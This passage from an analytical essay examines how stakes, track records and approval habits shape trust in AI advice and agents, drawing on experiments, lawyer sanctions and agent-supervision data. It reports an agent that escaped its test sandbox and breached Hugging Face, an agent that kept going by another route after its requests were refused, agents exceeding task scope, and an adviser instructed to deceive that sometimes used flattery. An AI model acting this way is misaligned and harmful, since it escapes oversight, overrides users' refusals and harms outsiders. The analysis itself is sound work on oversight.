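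Greiner and colleagues found that performance pay and tournaments made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. They measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the algorithm's. If someone first guesses €100 for an apartment and the algorithm gives €60, a final answer of €80 is a move of 50%. After the first apartment, performance pay increased the average move by about 9 percentage points when people believed the advice came from AI alone. Telling people that the algorithm also drew on human experts increased reliance too, especially among those on fixed pay.

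Moving closer to the algorithm's estimate was usually right, because the best prediction of the true price gave that estimate about sixteen times as much weight as the participant's own. People on performance pay therefore came closer to relying on the algorithm as much as they should have, but their final estimates were not significantly more accurate. Their first guesses varied so much that moving slightly further towards the algorithm's estimate made little difference to the average error.

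*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier abstract from the same project by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, describes older experiments that found the reverse. In these experiments, by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), financial incentives led people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on a helpful algorithm. Extra effort improves calibration only if it produces something better than the advice. A person who works hard at a task they are bad at may become more willing to reject a good answer.

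### Why the results differ

| Task | Stake | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Researchers tried to hold it constant | Fewer wrong suggestions followed | Better on the AI's errors |
| Simulated driving (Ebinger and colleagues) | Half the payment, with rain and swerves | Fell by 2 points out of 7 | More takeovers and more monitoring | Unclear, because the car also seemed less reliable |
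| Virtual ramp | A simulated fall from 0.5 or 70 metres | None | More checking of full diagnoses | Could not show, because the system made no errors |
| Diagnosis (Johnson) | £1.50 or £4.50, mild or deadly disease | None detected | More wrong advice followed | Worse, on weak evidence |
| Film questions (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Nothing, or $0.10 per answer | Confidence in answers stayed high with AI | Fewer requests for advice | Slightly better, but still very poor |
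| Apartment prices (Greiner and colleagues) | Fixed pay, performance pay or a tournament | No clear change in how credible the algorithm seemed | More weight on the algorithm | Closer to the best weight, with no clear gain in accuracy |

Whether users could check the system themselves may explain why the experiments' results differ. People solving a maze could trace the path, drivers could look at the road, and the operator on the ramp could take readings. In all three cases, people with more at stake checked more or followed fewer of the system's errors. Participants in the diagnosis task had no comparable way to check. They could look at the image for longer, but they had to judge subtle differences in shape and posture, and nobody told them afterwards whether they were right. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps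 because this spread the responsibility.

The apartment experiment also fits this explanation. Nobody could verify a price, and people with more at stake relied more on the algorithm. This was appropriate because the algorithm was much better than they were. In the diagnosis task, relying more on the AI also meant accepting its 12 errors. If the explanation is right, higher stakes push people who cannot check an answer towards whichever source they think is better, and the result depends on whether they have judged the source correctly.

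Money also reduced participants' use of the AI on the film questions, which is harder to explain. They could search their memories or the internet, but many would have had no sure way to tell that an answer was wrong. The money may have encouraged the few who remembered the film to trust their own memory. Earlier research is mixed too. Ebinger and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions cost more, and another in which higher risk did not reduce reliance on navigation advice.

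Comparing these experiments provides weak evidence, because their tasks differ in many ways besides how easily people can check the answers. A better test would keep Johnson's images and bonuses but mark the symptoms on half of the images. If ease of checking is what matters, the larger bonus should reduce overreliance on the AI for the marked images and increase it for the others. The test would also need several hundred people and the same accuracy target for everyone.

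The sums in these experiments are also tiny. Outside the laboratory, a larger stake can make it worth paying someone else, such as a lawyer, to check the AI's advice. But users have to suspect that the advice might be wrong before they would pay for a check, and the former Aldi employee kept relying on AI even after the tribunal's warning.

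## AI advice: errors discovered late or never

People usually start to doubt an adviser after earlier advice has turned out badly. Many good outcomes give them grounds for trust even when the adviser has nothing to lose, so a track record can replace a stake. A record can even be better evidence, because it also reflects skill, while a stake only gives the adviser a reason to try. Stakes and records both depend on somebody discovering errors. With a stake, a court or regulator could discover them, but a user's own record of an adviser includes only the outcomes the user has learned about.

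### How many outcomes a user needs

Suppose one AI adviser is right 95% of the time and another 70%, and a user has learned whether two answers from each were right. The chance that both were right is about 90% for the better adviser (0.95 × 0.95) and 49% for the worse one (0.70 × 0.70). If the user first thought an adviser was equally likely to be either kind, two right answers should raise their estimate that it is the better one only from 50% to about 65%, which is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.49).

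Twenty known outcomes are usually enough to tell an adviser that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. The better adviser gets at least 18 right about 92% of the time, and the worse one less than 4% of the time. Errors are more informative than right answers. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is the better one by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while each error divides them by 0.30/0.05, or 6, so it takes about six right answers to make up for one error.

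Errors are the outcomes that users are most likely to miss. People often hear nothing more after taking advice and assume that it was fine. If a user notices one error in ten and counts every other answer as right, an adviser that is right 70% of the time seems right 97% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time seems right 99.5% of the time. The gap appears to be 2.5 percentage points instead of 25, and the user may not detect it even after hundreds of answers.

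When errors take years to discover, a user's record of an AI's accuracy is out of date by the time it is long enough to be useful. Someone who asks one pension question a month, and learns each outcome ten years later, needs more than eleven years to collect twenty outcomes. By then the provider will have replaced the model many times. Users can instead rely on someone else's record, such as an independent tester's results on hundreds of questions with known answers, as long as those questions resemble their own.

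### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how accurate an adviser is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a same-sized scale model of the Earth. The questions were hard, and students got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

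The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, so that it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on that question. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
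|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The AI's record affected whether it persuaded people only when they had received feedback. Even then, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

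Experiment 3 was a harder test for the AI because the fifth question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, which removed the concern that the students in the first two experiments had differed. The 10-point gap between 38% and 48% without feedback is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people preferred the worse adviser. But the AI's four consecutive errors did nothing to protect them.

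These participants had the right answer, and 67% of them gave it up on the advice of an AI that had been right four times out of four, so the figure does not show that feedback succeeded. Their decision was still reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence in these experiments were wrong. The AI's record made it look more reliable than their own certainty, but a user can't tell from an adviser's record which of its answers are wrong.

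The other 217 students in Experiment 3 received a one-line hint stating the supposed answer instead of a conversation. On the fifth question, the hint persuaded 17% of them, while the conversation persuaded 42% of the students who had one. Much of the AI's influence therefore came from its arguments, and an AI can argue for both true and false answers.

People sometimes noticed an error without becoming warier of the adviser. In the Experiment 3 conversations without feedback, when the AI disagreed with participants on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They often resisted false claims, then relied on the AI just as much on the fifth question. Opinions and behaviour also differed in Experiment 1, where participants rated the consistently wrong AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate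 deception were about equally likely explanations for its errors, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. If a provider steered its users towards a bad product, they might also take this for an honest mistake.

### AI and human advisers compared

In Experiment 4, adults recruited online each had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Across all five conversations, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time if the adviser was AI and 65% if it was human, including conversations in which the adviser supported their original answer. In the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, AI advisers who disagreed with the participant persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. People relied on the AI before they had evidence of its accuracy, and a good record added little to their reliance.

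The gap probably reflects how well each side argued. Human advisers had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned, which contradicted their own about half the time. They also often knew little about the question. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Participants were told only that they were talking to "an advisor", and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so beliefs about what a human adviser had to lose are unlikely to explain the gap. Maier and colleagues also found that people trusted AI advisers more than human ones, though the advice did not change what people donated.

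A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. This may be because people expect software to behave consistently, or because the human advisers' weak explanations cancelled the credit they earned by being right. Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so it is unknown whether people without feedback would judge human advisers any better.

These experiments exaggerate how misleading an AI adviser usually is. The models could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers had let them, and a user who expects a good answer from a leading model is often right. The researchers also told participants not to look anything up and paid them nothing for accuracy. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people might calibrate better with more at stake, but even a user with a lot to lose cannot learn from an outcome they never see. Each experiment also lasted only one session,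 while real users may consult the same system for years. Even then, their experience with a model can stop being useful when the model is withdrawn. Jones and colleagues had to change models for Experiment 4 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

### Personal advice and how people feel afterwards

Outside the laboratory, most people seem to follow an AI's personal advice after one conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Giving the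 model personal information about the user raised the figure for personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Luettgau and colleagues used AI graders to rate the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no reliable difference from low-stakes advice. They see this as a possible sign of miscalibration. But following both equally often would be sensible if the high-stakes advice was as sound as the rest, and the 60% figure does not measure whether people checked the advice first. Participants also chose their own topics, so the stakes did not vary at random.

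The advice was rarely dangerous. A filter screened every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore shows how readily people follow mostly harmless advice, but it is weaker evidence about unfiltered chatbots or people in crisis.

The advice also did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice rated its effect on their mood about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

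That result matters for judging a chatbot's track record, because feeling better is often the only feedback a person gets on personal advice. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion about a marriage and feels better may credit the chatbot, although the same improvement might have followed a suggestion about gardening. People already prepared to change their lives may also have been more likely to follow advice and to feel better. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers.

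People pay attention to the reasons an AI gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. This protects users from poorly argued errors, but participants in Jones and colleagues' study often accepted false answers that came with fluent explanations. Flattery may matter too. When someone in that study disagreed with the AI, it had about 2.5 times the odds of winning them over if it opened with flattery. Luettgau and colleagues found a similar link between flattery and following advice. Neither team varied flattery at random, so the link may not be causal.

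### Health, legal and financial advice

How soon an error becomes visible depends on the subject, and so does the chance that the user will connect it with the advice.

| Advice | When an error shows | What can hide it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Hours for a dangerous dose, years for a missed disease | Many people recover after bad advice, and some get worse after good advice | The patient, and whoever funds later treatment |
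| Legal | Weeks or months if an opponent or judge checks, decades for a badly drafted will | A settlement, or a contract that nobody disputes | The client, and sometimes the lawyer |
| Financial | Days for a missed tax deadline, decades for a poor pension choice | Market movements | The saver |

Financial errors can be too small to notice at first. Suppose someone invests £10,000 for 30 years at 5% annual growth before fees. An annual fee of 0.5% leaves about £37,500, and a fee of 1% leaves about £32,400. A chatbot that recommends the more expensive fund costs the saver about £5,000, but after the first year the difference is only £50, far less than the investment would gain or lose from share price movements in an ordinary week.

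Researchers can discover errors in medical advice that individual patients would not, by asking many people about cases with known answers. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent information and were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions. Newer models may do better, but a patient at home has no known answer to check the advice against.

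Surveys can count only the errors people have discovered. In Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 23% of AI users said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, and 18% of UK adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Uswitch is a commercial comparison site, and some respondents may have blamed a chatbot for bad luck. Others will have been harmed by bad advice without knowing it, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 23%.

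In all three subjects, the user normally bears the loss unless they discover the error and can make the provider pay, as Air Canada's customer did.

### Lawyers who pay for invented citations

Lawyers who use AI can be punished for its errors in documents they sign. Language models sometimes invent court cases, complete with names and dates, which researchers call *hallucinations*. An opponent or judge can look up a citation in minutes, so these errors are found much sooner than most bad advice.

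Penalties for lawyers who cite cases invented by AI can be severe. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about citing four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can also hurt the client. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case in which the legal fee award exceeded $85,000.

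Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings, which had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Langham (2026) counted 668 US instances in 2026 up to late July, of which people representing themselves accounted for 405 and lawyers for 256.

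### Whether the lawyers' stake has reduced the errors

The number of cases kept rising for several years despite sanctions. Langham's US count was 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, notes that the problem persisted despite ethics courses for lawyers and court orders on AI use. Rule 11 lets US federal judges penalise lawyers for not properly checking their filings. Rodriguez (2026) reviewed decisions under the rule and concluded that inconsistent sanctions had failed to deter lawyers.

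The condition for care suggests why. Suppose a lawyer thinks an AI-drafted document has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and that checking every citation would take $600 worth of time. Checking is worth it for the lawyer only if an invented case would cost them at least $12,000 on average ($600/0.05). Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of Langham's 524 instances from 2025, or about 19%. At that rate, a $7,500 fine amounts to an expected loss of about $1,400. The rate for lawyers may be higher, because the 524 instances include people representing themselves. Lawyers can also lose clients or their licence, and if they thought that likely, it would often justify the check.

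Many lawyers may not have considered the risk. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers filing invented cases unwittingly. A lawyer who puts the chance of an invented case at one in a thousand would find checking worthwhile only if the average loss from filing one were at least $600,000. Specialist legal tools can encourage this confidence because they search real legal documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found these tools still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time.

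The number of cases has started to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted about 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. The database now has 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. On the other hand, lawyers' use of AI may have increased, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could have fallen even while the number of filings with invented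 cases was rising. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted filings.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of whether having a professional stake makes people more careful. Both groups have access to better AI, and both can lose a case or have to pay costs, but only lawyers risk their licence and their living. If those risks had made lawyers much more careful, their share of instances should have dropped. In Langham's figures, lawyers and the few others who weren't self-represented litigants accounted for 41% of US instances in 2025 and 39% in 2026. This small drop is weak evidence that sanctions have worked, although it could hide a real effect if AI use grew faster among lawyers.

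An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch. Charlotin's database also includes real cases that a filing misrepresents, and catching those errors requires reading the judgment. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists will avoid the most embarrassing error but may still give the client bad advice.

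## AI agents: approving actions whose cost falls on others

Someone who gets bad advice can check it before acting on it. An AI agent takes the action itself, so its user can prevent an error only by limiting the agent beforehand, refusing a particular action, or interrupting in time. If an approved action goes wrong, the harm may fall on someone other than the person who approved it.

### From permission to repair

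Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from its database. The agent writes a command that would also delete some customers' only records, along with their unshipped orders.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the error | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The developer gives the agent access to the live database | The developer or employer, by giving it a copy instead | The employer, for the time needed to set up a copy |
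| Action | The agent chooses a command | The agent, if its training makes it pause and ask | The employer, for computing |
| Approval | The agent requests permission to run the command | The developer, by reading it | The developer, in time and attention |
| Damage | The command deletes real orders | Anyone watching who interrupts quickly enough | Customers, who lose orders, and the employer, who loses sales |
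| Repair | Staff restore yesterday's backup | Nobody, though a recent backup limits the loss | The employer, for staff time, and customers whose orders came in after the backup |

The developer has the most control over the first three steps but suffers little of the harm from the last two. The customers suffer some of that harm, though they didn't choose the agent or see the command. The agent loses nothing at any step, which is the accountability asymmetry DeBardeleben describes.

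One decision about an agent's permissions can cover a whole day's work, while approving its actions individually may take hundreds of decisions. If the developer had given the agent only a copy of the database, it could not have deleted any real orders, even if the developer later approved its actions carelessly.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise agents built on the company's Claude models. Much of its evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval so that it runs without asking, and can interrupt it at any time. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds.

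| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

For auto-approval, new users are those with fewer than 50 sessions, and the higher figure is for people who have reached 750. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

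That interpretation is plausible, but interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when the damage is instant. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but a payment or deletion may be complete before anyone reacts. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. People who had bad experiences may have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more satisfied users in the experienced group.

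Users may also be right to check an agent less as it improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic sells the agent it was studying.

A second set of data covers 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. About 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed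 the work later, or whether some of the riskiest actions were tests.

### What developers read before they approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 21% often or very often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36% did so for using the internet or connected tools. 64% often approved at least one of the seven types this way. That figure includes people who are careless about only one type, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

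Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant. Code review cannot replace action review, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

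Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards. This does not support the idea that experienced users replace approval with other forms of oversight. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, although 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

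Developers who knew about the dangers of agents reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show whether developers learned of the risks before or after they began approving actions this way, and some may have learned of them through their own lax approvals. All these answers are self-reported.

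For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, had the agent generate it, tested that it ran and shipped it without reading it.

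People relaxed selectively, though. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. The limits people set did not always work as they expected. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. When another refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

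Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. They also cite a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even less overreach than reviewing each action. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to the approval step.

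### When less checking is misplaced trust

Suppose one action in 1,000 causes a $2,000 loss, so the average loss is $2 per action. Reviewing an action takes 20 seconds, which costs $0.33 if the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. An attentive reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful actions saves an average of $1.40 per review, more than four times what the review costs. If habit cuts the catch rate to 10%, below the break-even rate of about 17%, each review saves only $0.20, less than it costs.

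A user who has stopped reading the requests may therefore be right to turn them off, even if they know exactly how often the agent causes harm. But it would be better still to read only the requests that need attention. Suppose all the harmful actions are among the 5% that delete, send or pay for something. The table shows the results of each approach over 1,000 actions.

| Approach | Cost of reviewing | Losses prevented | Net saving |
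|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 attentively | $330 | $1,400 | $1,070 |
| Review all 1,000 out of habit | $330 | $200 | −$130 |
| Review none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review only the 50 risky ones attentively | $16.50 | $1,400 | $1,383.50 |

The last approach involves 95% less checking than the first and has the best result. It depends on someone knowing which actions are risky, and that is harder when a harmless-looking command has a side effect. Still, it shows that doing fewer reviews is not evidence of misplaced trust.

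The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer bears the whole loss. If the developer at the online shop bears only a tenth of it, an attentive review saves the developer $0.14, so a purely self-interested developer would skip it. The customers and the employer would then lose the other $1.26 of benefit. The developer would have to bear about 24% of the loss for the review to be worthwhile to them. The same condition for care that applied to the delegate applies here to the user.

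A second developer would bear the whole loss but believes that only one action in 10,000 is harmful. This developer also expects a review to save $0.14, and skips it. Both developers act the same way, but only the second, who underestimates the risk, has misplaced trust. The first knows the risk and lets other people bear it, which is moral hazard. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask users how often they think an agent's actions cause harm and compare the answers with the real rate. Neither Anthropic's records nor the two developer surveys include that comparison.

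One result from Wu and colleagues is consistent with moral hazard. Sixty-five of their respondents worked on software whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, often to people outside the development team. For six of the seven types of action, these respondents reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. They may have relied on later testing to catch errors, so this doesn't prove they cared less. Having a stake themselves does seem to matter to developers. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, respondents would accept less autonomy from an AI system on work where they were responsible for the outcome.

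### Consulting, drafting and acting

People become warier of an AI system as it gains control, at least when they consider the question in advance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 people in the United States and United Kingdom how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas. For each of six new tasks, participants then chose which adviser they would consult, if any, and which they would allow to act for them. They also read messages from five friends asking for advice, and chose whether to write each reply themselves or let an adviser draft it for them to review.

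Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because the tasks were the same. The drafting tasks involved different situations, which could account for some of the difference.

Who would bear the consequences seemed to matter much less. Three tasks were personal, such as apologising or handling a conflict with someone close. In the other three, which were dividing a charitable donation, screening job candidates and moderating online content, a mistake would mostly hurt strangers.

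| | Refused to consult any adviser | Refused to let any adviser act |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tasks | 11% | 37% |
| Tasks affecting others | 13% | 40% |

These figures suggest that people protect a stranger's job application about as much as their own apology. There is a case for more caution with the application, because the candidate can't refuse the AI system or correct its mistake. The comparison is less clear, though, because a bad apology also hurts the person who receives it.

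The tasks were hypothetical, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly. Participants let an adviser act in 62% of choices, although they had only seen it give advice on other problems. They also didn't face the deadlines or the stream of requests that made the developers less careful. People who are cautious when they first grant permission may become less cautious after many approvals.

### Payments and purchases

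A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent about $250,000 instead of a small tip, which shows what can happen when nobody has to approve a payment. Its owner, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of making $1 million, and according to Finder he told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days, a stranger on X asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot sent about 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439.

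Pash bore the loss, but he probably could not have sold the tokens for anything like the headline figure of $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth, because there were too few buyers. The tokens had also been a gift from strangers who had created a cryptocurrency in the bot's name, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site.

Ordinary investors can now make a similar mistake with their savings. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026, and Finder found that all five leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Robinhood said customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers doesn't cover losses from an agent's unwise or unintended trades, because it only replaces assets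 that go missing when a broker fails.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat an AI agent's mistaken order as authorised because the customer authorised the agent. The article compares this to giving someone your credit card and having them buy the wrong item. It says American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against mistaken AI purchases. Its account of the banks' position relies mainly on one technology executive, and the law may be less settled than he suggests. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky".

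Google's payment protocol for agents can show what information each party saw before a disputed transaction, but it does not help a user whose agent bought something they had not approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) describes researchers who think this gap is the main weakness of AI agents. They argue that if an agent misreads an instruction to exchange $10,000 and loses it all on an unauthorised bet, nobody currently has to repay the user.

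Making Air Canada pay for its chatbot's error is consistent with making shoppers pay for their agents' errors, because in both cases the party that chose to use the AI system pays. A shop that fills an agent's order did not choose the agent, and if banks reversed every unwanted order, the shop could end up paying for a mistake it had no way to prevent. Charging the shopper also gives the shopper a reason to check, because someone who bears the whole loss gains the full $1.40 from an attentive review. The weakness of this rule is that the provider pays nothing, even though it can make the agent more accurate for everybody.

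### Harm to people who never used the agent

In July 2026, an AI agent caused losses at an organisation that had not asked it to do anything. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when an agent escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). It broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported a security incident the week before OpenAI said, on July 21, that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

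Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had also gained access to four other public services. The scale of the damage is less certain. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, writes that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, and that OpenAI's agents had been probing the company since May. Cross also reports that OpenAI slowed its research afterwards, so OpenAI bore some of the consequences too.

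The five steps look different in this case. OpenAI controlled the permissions and the test environment, while Hugging Face was involved only in the damage and the repair. Hugging Face had not asked the agent to do anything, so it could not have protected itself by trusting the agent less or reading its requests more carefully. A user can stop using an agent that makes mistakes, but an outsider has no such choice and may never see the agent's record.

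If anyone's trust was misplaced, it was OpenAI's trust in its own precautions. A single breach would be weak evidence of that, since even a well-judged risk sometimes ends badly. But if the agents had already been probing Hugging Face for two months, as Cross reports, the company is more likely to have underestimated the danger.

However, accurate estimates alone would not have protected the outsiders. Suppose the entire $2,000 loss in the earlier example falls on them, and the operator knows that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a $0.33 review would catch 70% of harmful actions. The review would still save the operator nothing, so it will skip the review unless it cares about the outsiders or expects a lawsuit, a fine or damage to its reputation.

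## Therapy chatbots: care without a professional's duties

Psychotherapists have strong reasons to treat patients carefully, because they risk lawsuits, fines and their careers if they don't. Patients need this protection because they are often in distress and can seldom judge the quality of their treatment. Many people now take problems they might have taken to a therapist to chatbots, which have no licence or career to lose.

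### What a therapist must do and can lose

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes many of a therapist's duties. The American Psychological Association's code of conduct requires psychologists to avoid harming or exploiting patients, work within their competence, refer patients they aren't trained to help, and keep what patients tell them confidential. Psychologists who end treatment should normally prepare the patient and suggest other providers. US states enforce similar standards through licensing, including training in responding to suicide risk and reporting signs of abuse.

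The table compares a therapist's position with that of chatbots and their providers.

| Human therapist | Therapy chatbot | General chatbot used for therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Can lose a licence | Has no licence, though some US states penalise providers that offer AI therapy | Has no licence, and the provider can say it never offered therapy |
| Can face a malpractice claim | Users can sue the provider on other grounds, such as negligence or a defective product | The same, but it is harder to argue that the provider took on a therapist's duties |
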